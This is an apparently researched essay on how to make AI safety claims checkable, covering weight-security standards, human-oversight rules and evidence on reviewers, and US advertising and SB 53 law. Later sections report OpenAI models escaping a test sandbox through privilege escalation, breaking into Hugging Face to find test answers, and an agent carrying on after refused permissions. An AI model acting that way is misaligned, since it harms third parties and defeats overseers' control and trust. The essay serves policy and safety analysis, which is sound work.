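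Anthropic has its own scale, with numbers easily confused with RAND's. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a tier of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with separate standards for security and deployment. The security standard was aimed mainly at thieves without state backing. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company narrowed this standard on May 14, 2025, the same month the company first applied it to a model. A revised footnote excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", whereas the earlier one had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

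RAND's SL3 covers insiders, and one of its examples is a senior member of the research team. If such a person stole the weights, the theft would count against a claim of SL3 security but perhaps not against a claim of ASL-3 security. Anthropic published the change, so anyone who compared the versions could see that the company was promising less, but this wasn't visible from the label "ASL-3" alone.

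Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised it three more times by the end of May. A claim to meet the policy therefore needs a version number, just as a claim about a model does.

In October 2024, Anthropic also described the controls it planned for ASL-3. More than one person would have to authorize access to the weights, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. The company called these descriptions non-binding and left out sensitive details. Still, claims about controls are easier to check than claims about attackers. For example, an auditor can test whether a second approval is required by asking an engineer to try to access the weights without it.

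### What official guidance requires

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on deploying AI systems securely. They wrote it for organizations that use their own premises or private clouds to run AI systems built by someone else. The agencies advised these organizations to isolate the stored weights, harden the interfaces to them, check inputs, monitor the model's behavior and test again after updates. The advice covers several meanings of "secure" but sets no threshold that a deployment could fail.

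The main European document is now EN 304 223, a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (ETSI, 2025) sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to disposal, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026, to adopt it. Estonia's adopted it in December 2025, and its catalog entry, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EVS, 2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. In *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, Woolslayer (2026) also notes that the standard is not itself a requirement, though he expects it to influence audits and purchasing.

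The part headed "Secure Deployment" is mostly about communication. Operators must tell users how the system handles their data, explain its limits and inform them of security updates. They should also help users during an incident. Technical duties, such as protecting against theft or prompt injection, are in other parts, so a company could satisfy everything under "Secure Deployment" and still have poorly guarded weights.

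Outsiders can check some of the technical duties. Companies must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and anyone can look for it. Developers must also release cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of a file) for the model components they share with others. Recipients can use these hashes to detect a swapped file.

Other requirements are much harder to apply. Where weights could be confidential, developers must put "proportionate protections in place", which almost any set of protections might satisfy. The requirement that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is too strict because it sets no limit on the attacker's skill or effort. Under a literal reading, a single successful attack would put a system in breach, and probably no current system would pass. Specifying which attacker developers must defend against would fix both requirements.

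ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable principles" in the specification that preceded EN 304 223. A company can track its progress on all of them without showing anyone else. A companion document gives guidance on assessing conformity, but nothing in the standard itself stops a company from declaring that it conforms.

### Common Criteria

Buyers of computer equipment had the same difficulty with "secure" decades ago. In the 1990s, governments in North America and Europe developed the Common Criteria, now an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A vendor that wants a certificate writes a security target, a document that identifies the exact product, version and configuration to be evaluated (the "target of evaluation") and lists the threats the product should counter. The document also states assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as that administrators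 are competent and honest. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a national body certifies the result.

Many certificates also carry an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7, which indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Buyers easily mistake it for a measure of how strong an attacker the product can resist.

Microsoft's Windows 2000 was certified at level 4 in October 2002. The evaluation used a threat description that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts to breach security, and expressly excluded determined, well-funded attackers. The Blaster worm's spread through Windows 2000 computers the following summer therefore hardly contradicted the certificate. "Certified at level 4" was misleading on its own, but anyone who read the security target could learn what Microsoft had and had not claimed.

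An AI company could write such a document today. The company would have to specify the attacker and say whether the target was the weights, the model or the whole product.

### "Validated" and "compliant" under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the current US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and guards the keys. It gives the word "validated" an unusually precise meaning, because a module qualifies only if an accredited laboratory has tested it and a joint US and Canadian program has issued a certificate. The numbered certificate names the module, its version and the environments in which the laboratory tested it. Anyone can look up the certificate in NIST's public database.

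"FIPS compliant" expresses the vendor's own opinion that its product follows the standard, with no certificate to support it. The opinion may well be correct, but US agencies that need cryptography for sensitive data generally have to use validated modules, and NIST treats unvalidated encryption as equivalent to no encryption.

A buyer can check "validated" in a few minutes, with no knowledge of cryptography, by finding the certificate and comparing its version number with the product's. Every claim that an AI company's security aligns with a RAND level is closer to "compliant", because RAND wrote the levels as a reference and does not certify anyone.

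### Where the comparison strains

A product can change while it is being certified. Windows 2000 had been on sale for 32 months when it got its certificate. Anthropic released at least three models between June and September 2026. If certification took even one year, the certificate would describe a model that many customers had stopped using.

If a vendor fixes a flaw in a validated module, the fixed version is a different module, which the old certificate does not automatically cover. The validation program has a faster route for security fixes, but for a while customers may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed one without a certificate. AI companies would face this choice constantly. After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks. A rule that discouraged such repairs would make customers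 less safe.

A certificate may also cover the wrong part of a system. In 2010, the German security firm SySS examined USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim that used validated encryption. The password program on the user's computer always sent the same signal to unlock a drive, whatever its password was, so a small tool could send that signal without the password. NIST said the weakness appeared to lie in the software, outside the module it had certified. The files were readable even though the certificate was accurate. Similarly, a certificate for the storage of a model's weights would not show that the model is protected against hidden instructions in a web page.

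An encryption algorithm has one correct output for each input and key, so a laboratory can check a module's outputs against a list. No such list exists for a model's responses to every web page it might read.

These objections are weaker against claims about theft. The storage, access rules and hardware that protect weights change more slowly than models do, and Google, for example, describes a common security infrastructure. A certificate for such a system could outlast several models. Filters and the models themselves need something quicker. Sidhpurwala and his co-authors propose that system cards keep a running record of reported and fixed hazards, each with its own identifier, like the numbers that identify software vulnerabilities. A customer could then see which known problems the current version still had, though the record would not prove the product secure.

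Retesting after each important change would help more. ETSI says developers "should" treat major updates as new versions and test them again. Woolslayer, who works for HackerOne, which sells such testing, describes this as a requirement of the standard, but it is only a recommendation. A company could skip the new tests and still meet every "shall" provision.

### A checkable version of "securely deployed"

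A company that wanted to be held to the phrase would split it up. With invented details, it might write:

> These statements describe Model X version 4.2 and the systems that serve it on December 1, 2026. Ten outside professionals, starting with an ordinary employee's login, spent four months and $1 million trying to steal the weights and failed. No employee can export the weights without a second person's approval. We make no claim about attacks by intelligence agencies. An attacker who controls one web page that Model X reads can make it send out a user's private data in fewer than 1 percent of sessions. An outside laboratory measured this in 2,000 sessions that it wrote and kept secret. When we test the model's hacking skills, we run it on computers with no connection to any outside network. We publish our claim about misuse by customers separately. The laboratory may inspect our systems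 and logs, repeat any of these tests and publish its verdict. The statements about theft expire when we change how we store the weights or who can reach them, and the statement about web pages expires when we change the model or its filters.

One engineer acting alone to export the weights would disprove the sentence about approval, and one working network connection would disprove the sentence about hacking tests. The laboratory can check for both directly. These sentences are stronger than the report of the failed theft, which covers only one team.

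The expiry dates would be inconvenient, because if the company adjusts its filters every week, it has to repeat the web-page test every week or stop making the claim. It could automate most of that work, but the laboratory would have to keep writing new test sessions. Otherwise, the company might end up with filters that recognize the old ones.

If an intelligence agency stole the weights, the report of the ten professionals would still be true. A customer with reason to fear intelligence agencies would know from the statement that it offered no protection against them.

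## "Human oversight": a person present or a person able to intervene

Filters, training and network controls all fail sometimes, and companies often name a person as the last safeguard. "Under human oversight" may mean that this person can prevent harm, or only that somebody is there. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use the first, stricter meaning in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

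### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve each action before the system takes it, watch the system and stop it if something goes wrong, or review its work afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses similar categories, describing a human as "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and handling exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting goals and reviewing overall performance.

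Human oversight of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) can mean approving each action, watching the agent work, or reading its log afterward. Suppose the agent starts emailing a company's customer list to a stranger, one page at a time. A person who approves each action could refuse the first email and keep the whole list private. A person watching might stop the third email, after two pages have leaked. A person who reads the log the next morning can only report the leak and try to prevent another.

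Even "a person approves it" can mean several things. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval prompts of several coding agents. Claude Code's default mode and a restricted mode of Google's Gemini CLI asked before every action. OpenAI's Codex asked only when an action would reach outside its sandbox, an isolated area where it can work freely. Devin asked the user to approve a plan at the start and the finished code at the end, so nobody approved the steps in between.

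A product's type of oversight can change while the phrase "human oversight" still fits. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code used to ask for approval of every file write and shell command by default. New sessions on several plans began defaulting to "auto mode" on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a classifier decides whether each risky action may go ahead, and a person takes over the approvals only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. "Claude Code works under human oversight" would have been a fair description in both July and September, even though software was doing most of the approving in September.

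Anthropic's marketing is fairly open that a person is not always present. In *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer runs three or four sessions at once and will "just check in when I need to," though he goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams. When he isn't approving steps, he is at most watching. Another customer lets agents work overnight and reviews the finished code in the morning. OpenAI has promised constant oversight, which is more than either of them provides.

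### Article 14, one requirement at a time

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It divides this oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The table covers the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

| Provision | Requirement | Possible test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
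| 14(1) | People can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use | Check that overseers have a working interface | How much harm they must prevent |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimize risks | Check that the documents set this aim | Any required result |
| 14(3) | Oversight measures are "commensurate" with the risks, autonomy and context | Check that the provider identified measures before sale | What counts as commensurate |
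| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Quiz them and plant anomalies | A pass mark |
| 14(4)(b) | They can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI output | Interview them | Any effect on their decisions |
| 14(4)(c) | They can "correctly interpret" the output | Compare their readings with known answers | How accurate they must be |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Try each option | What to do about output that nobody can reverse |
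| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Press the stop button | A time limit and a definition of "safe state" |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Look for two confirmations in the log | How competent they must be |

The two-person rule is the easiest to test, because a log with only one confirmation would show a breach. But it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate there under EU or national law. The stop button is the next easiest to test because an inspector can press it, but a system that takes an hour to halt might still comply.

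"Correctly interpret" is much harder to apply. Seth and Sankarapu object that the Act gives no threshold for how faithful an interpretation must be and no method for verifying it. A provider could satisfy a lenient reading of the requirement with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that seem to have influenced the output most, even though the map might give a poor account of what the model computed.

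Paragraph 4 also requires only that the provider deliver the system so that overseers are "enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". If a hospital's overseers had good tools and training but still missed every error for a year, the provider could argue that it had complied.

The overseers' task is also likely to be difficult, because they have to catch the errors that other safeguards have missed. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 14 is particularly concerned with risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

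Article 14 does not apply yet, so no company can breach it. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Most coding agents fall outside both groups, so the companies that offer them can still define "human oversight" as they choose.

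### Two standards in draft

ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is meant for all types of organizations and covers the whole life of an AI system. It extends an earlier specification on whether people can control automated AI systems. The draft went to a 12-week international ballot on November 24, 2025. Because the document offers guidance, a company could follow it without committing to any particular result.

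The European draft, prEN 18229-3, is more likely to fill the gaps in Article 14. It contains requirements as well as guidance, and an annex matches its clauses to the AI Act. Germany published its version on August 7, 2026, and took comments until October 7. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists three categories of oversight: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no category for approving every action, although the section on biometric identification has a heading about preventing unreviewed results.

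Other headings address points on which the Act is silent or vague. "Reaction timeframe" could supply the missing time limit. It comes under risk management, which suggests that each company would set its own limit, but that would still be an improvement if the company had to state the figure, because an inspector could then check whether the company meets it. "Testing for automation bias" goes further than the Act's call for awareness, and other headings cover overloaded overseers and cases in which a person can't technically intervene in real time.

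### How much reviewers catch

Lawmakers were asking people to oversee algorithms long before coding agents existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 of these policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight they require. He argued that the policies can also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He proposed that agencies show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

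A 2019 experiment he ran with Yiling Chen helps explain his doubts. Participants read the files of criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the score did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. Participants were free to ignore the score, but they let it anchor their judgment.

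*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. One form of help, showing people the model's answers directly, made them much more accurate on the 46 but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76, where a human check would have been most useful.

In the largest recent experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so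 using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with its classifier, and the study's design probably made people look worse than they are. The testers worked in a test environment, where deleting a folder would not have harmed them. Anthropic also did not publish how often people or the classifier refused harmless commands in the study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 percent. But real developers would have to be several times as careful as the testers to match the classifier, and the decline over a session is hard to attribute to the test environment.

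Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent reported in Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and a few reports had both problems. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A user who sees only that prompt is present but doesn't have enough information to decide whether to intervene.

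### Time, skill and authority

Defenders of human oversight reply that these studies mostly observe hurried people with poor tools, and that reviewers should do better with time, training and real authority. The evidence supports the claims about time and training better than the claim about authority.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28 percent) in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51 percent) in the second round.

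Skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating may not make people better at checking. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates the benefit of looking longer.

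The same experiment shows how quickly vigilance can fade. Participants fixed the hidden defect 12 times out of 24 when it came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 time out of 11 when one correct task came in between. They were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 misses. A company therefore can't show that its oversight works by asking its reviewers whether they feel in control.

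Oversight also depends on what people are asked to review. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The higher rate shows that users are willing to refuse when they are asked infrequently and can understand what they are approving. It does not measure how well they spot danger, since they may reject a plan just because they want something different.

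The argument about authority is mostly conceptual. Gaube and colleagues hold that overseers need enough understanding to see when they should act and enough control for the action to work. An interview in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) illustrates the difference between formal and real control. A software practitioner refused several of an agent's permission requests, and the agent carried on using another approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit the refusals were meant to set.

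### Ten harmful actions among 10,000

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer catches 80 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. This reviewer is excellent by the standard of the experiments above.

The reviewer stops eight harmful actions a day and misses two, or about 730 misses a year. The reviewer also flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless actions, about 200 a day, so only one in 26 of the 208 flagged actions is harmful. Anyone investigating the flags will spend most of the day on harmless actions, and may well start approving flagged actions without checking them.

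The table compares this reviewer with two useless ones.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | 8 | 2 | 200 | 97.9% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 0.3 | 9.7 | 300 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The excellent reviewer and the random one approve nearly the same share of actions, so the 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code is, on its own, weak evidence of how carefully people read the prompts. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because the reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the excellent reviewer. Distinguishing good reviewing from bad requires both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

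Reading all 10,000 actions at 10 seconds each takes almost 28 hours, and investigating 208 flags for five minutes each adds another 17. The job therefore needs about six reviewers, each working eight hours without a break. One person could finish in a single shift only by spending less than three seconds on each action, and there is no reason to expect the 80 percent figure to hold at that speed.

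A company could have software screen the actions first. Anthropic found that an earlier version of its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. If the 0.4 and 17 percent rates held here, the software would flag about 40 harmless actions and eight harmful ones, which one person could investigate in four hours. But if that person recognized only 80 percent of the harmful actions flagged, the company would stop between six and seven of the ten harmful actions. It would save about 40 hours of work a day and let through one or two more harmful actions. That may be a sensible trade, but customers can't judge it if they know only that a human is involved.

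None of these figures shows whether the reviewer acts in time. If the 10,000 actions are spread evenly over 24 hours, the agents take one every 8.6 seconds. If a person who is watching needs two minutes to understand a problem and stop the system, the agents will take about 14 more actions in that time. Someone who reads the log the next day could have the same 80 percent detection rate and prevent nothing. For oversight by a person who takes over when needed, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring the "time to competent control" and what the agent does during the delay. The measurement should end when the person can handle the situation, which may be well after the alert appears.

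Finally, the reviewer needs the power to stop the action. If a flag only starts a discussion with a manager, and managers overrule half of the correct flags, the company stops four harmful actions a day instead of eight.

### Rewriting "under human oversight"

A useful claim about human oversight would report the reviewers' detection rate, false alarm rate, workload, time to intervene and power to stop an action. The detection rate is the hardest to measure, because nobody has a list of the harmful actions that reviewers missed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests planting materially wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. Ten planted proposals would be too few, because if reviewers caught eight, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 49 to 94 percent. If they caught 320 of 400, it would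 run from about 76 to 84 percent.

With the figures from the example, a company could write:

> Our agents take about 10,000 actions a day on customers' systems, and each action waits until one of eight trained reviewers approves it. A reviewer handles about 1,250 actions a day and spends a median of 10 seconds on each. From September 1 to November 19, 2026, an outside evaluator secretly planted five harmful-looking actions a day, 400 in all, and blocked any that a reviewer approved. The reviewers stopped 320 of the 400. They also stopped about eight truly harmful actions a day and wrongly stopped 2 percent of harmless ones. Any reviewer can halt all the agents without asking a manager. In 50 unannounced drills, every agent stopped within 30 seconds of the order. We will keep the detection rate above 75 percent. The evaluator has our logs, may repeat the test at any time, and publishes the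 result.

A repeat test in which reviewers stopped only 280 of 400 planted actions, or 70 percent, would refute the promise about the detection rate. Chance would be unlikely to explain the result, because reviewers who still stopped 80 percent on average would fall below 75 percent in fewer than one test in a hundred. A single drill in which a reviewer had to wait for a manager would refute the sentence about authority.

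The planted actions have to be rare, because reviewers who see one every few minutes will be more alert than usual. They also have to be about as hard to recognize as real harmful actions. If they are, a customer can estimate how many harmful actions reviewers miss, which the phrase "human oversight" alone does not make possible. For example, reviewers who catch 80 percent of the planted actions and stop eight real ones a day are probably letting two through.

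## Safety statements tested by courts and regulators

In the United States, people who want to hold a company to its statements about oversight, security or accuracy usually rely on laws against false advertising and deceptive business practices, which are much older than AI. Judges who apply these laws first ask whether the company stated a fact at all, which is close to asking whether the statement is falsifiable.

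### Fact and puffery

In the 1990s, Papa John's advertised with the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." Pizza Hut sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets competitors sue over false advertising. A jury agreed with Pizza Hut, and the trial judge banned the slogan and awarded Pizza Hut about $468,000. A federal appeals court reversed the judgment in *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000).

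The appeals judges treated a claim as fact if it was specific and measurable, so that evidence could prove it false. They treated a claim as puffery if it was a boast no reasonable buyer would rely on, or a claim of superiority too vague to be more than opinion. The slogan on its own was puffery because nobody can measure "better pizza".

However, Papa John's had also run advertisements comparing its fresh-tomato sauce and its dough with those of its rivals. The judges held that these advertisements turned the slogan into a factual claim that particular ingredients made a better pizza, and the evidence did not support it. Pizza Hut still lost, because it had not shown that the claim was material, meaning likely to influence what people bought.

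"Highly resistant to misuse" could also become a factual claim if a company printed it above a table of jailbreak rates. A literally true statement can still break these laws if it leaves a false impression. Anthropic's announcement of the Fable 5 bug bounty could have raised this issue, because only the system card disclosed that testers had attacked a different model.

A lawsuit can also provide access that outsiders normally lack. If a case survives the early motions, the plaintiff can demand internal documents, logs and testimony, and may be able to use them to check a claim that outsiders could not check when the company made it.

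### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it, under its 1984 policy statement on substantiation. The evidence required depends on the kind of claim, the harm if it is wrong, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that writes "tests show" must have those tests.

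Requiring companies to have evidence before they make claims makes a regulator's job much easier. If a company claims that fewer than 2 percent of ransomware requests succeed against its model but never tested this, it breaks the rule even if a later test finds a rate of 1 percent.

Competitors and customers who sue over a claim usually have to prove that it is false or misleading. In California, prosecutors can demand the evidence behind an advertising claim, but a state appeals court held in 2003 that private plaintiffs must prove for themselves that the claim is false.

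### One in 100,000, and 98 percent

Two AI companies have had to defend precise numerical claims. One was Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate", meaning the rate of serious invented statements, of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement after an investigation that, according to his office, found the company's figures were likely inaccurate. Pieces denied this and paid no fine. No court ruled on the figure, and Texas did not publish a measured rate.

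The claim had a threshold but lacked most of the other parts. Readers could not tell which errors counted as severe, who looked for them or in how many summaries. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need to find no severe errors in about 300,000 summaries to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, checking them would take one clinician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces may have had a faster method, but the company would have had to explain why that method could detect such rare errors.

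The settlement requires Pieces, for five years, either to define any such figure it advertises and explain the calculation, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings.

The FTC's 2025 case against Workado involved a claim that was much easier to test, that the company's tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, Workado said the tool had been trained on a wide range of material, but its developers had trained it to classify only academic writing. The FTC said independent testing on general text found an accuracy of 53 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

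A small test can refute a claim like Workado's. If a tool classifies 53 of 100 typical texts correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 63 percent, far below the advertised 98 percent. But the same tool might do very well on academic papers, so Workado could have had a defensible claim if it had stated the test conditions.

Workado also settled, so the 53 percent figure is an allegation, not a court's finding. The final order, from August 2025, forbids the company from advertising the tool's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The order imposed no fine.

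Both settlements contain requirements that the companies can easily avoid. Pieces has to define a metric only if it advertises one, and Workado could stop publishing percentages and call its detector "powerful" instead.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), written specifically for the largest AI developers, took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or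 evades control.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and not mislead the public about whether it does. It faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

The ban on misleading statements exempts those that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An engineer might sincerely write that a test computer has no route to the internet, but if nobody had looked for one, a court could find the statement unreasonable. The exception covers only statements, so a company that breaks its own framework through an honest misreading gets no explicit protection.

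That gap matters in the first prominent complaint under the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, the document in which it rates the dangers of its models and sets safeguards for them. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the framework therefore required special safeguards against deception, sabotage and hidden abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place before release.

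OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the new model's safety report. Based on tests and the judgment of its internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked this autonomy, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the wording ambiguous.

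Both the rule and the measurement were open to dispute, so the accusation was hard to prove or refute. The Midas Project reasonably argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, not alongside it. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, also pointed out that the law requires little of a company, which can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. A company is less likely to break its framework if it promises less in it.

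The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nine months later, it sued OpenAI over a different matter and relied on older laws.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account of what followed. The models were in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software from public repositories. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained greater privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access.

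The models then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. METR, which investigated in August, concluded that most of the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The models broke into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how it processes uploads, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They also used stolen credentials. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

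Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but it did not know whose. On July 21 OpenAI said that the models were its own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. KQED found that the break-in did not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is probably right, but the exclusion covers only models that deceive their developer to get around its controls during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply. The lawyer would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

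Several other states reacted before California sued. A coalition of 15 demanded information from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. Regulators' own statements can also be imprecise. Pennsylvania's announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but the model was unreleased and had escaped from a test.

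### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. Its claims are allegations, and no court has yet found that OpenAI deceived anyone.

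The table lists the main assurances as the state describes them. The last column contains arguments OpenAI could make but has not made in public.

| Assurance, as the state describes it | What would refute it | What the state alleges | A possible defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested under strict control and "constant oversight" | A period when nobody was overseeing the tests | For weeks, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Oversight was constant but failed to notice |
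| OpenAI had "robust monitoring" | Unclear without a detection rate | OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | "Robust" is puffery |
| Its sandboxes could prevent models from breaking out and doing damage | One damaging escape | The July attack and similar ones since | OpenAI described a design goal, not a guarantee |
| OpenAI's safeguards followed its own policies | A required safeguard that OpenAI had not put in place | OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its framework called for | The framework left room for judgment |

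The allegation about the framework comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

Most of these descriptions are the attorney general's paraphrases, and much depends on what OpenAI actually wrote, where and when. One escape would disprove "our models cannot leave the sandbox" but not "We test in sandboxes designed to contain our models." "Constant oversight" would also need a definition, because oversight can mean approving actions, watching them or reviewing them later. If it meant that a person had to be watching at all times, the claim could be checked against the logs.

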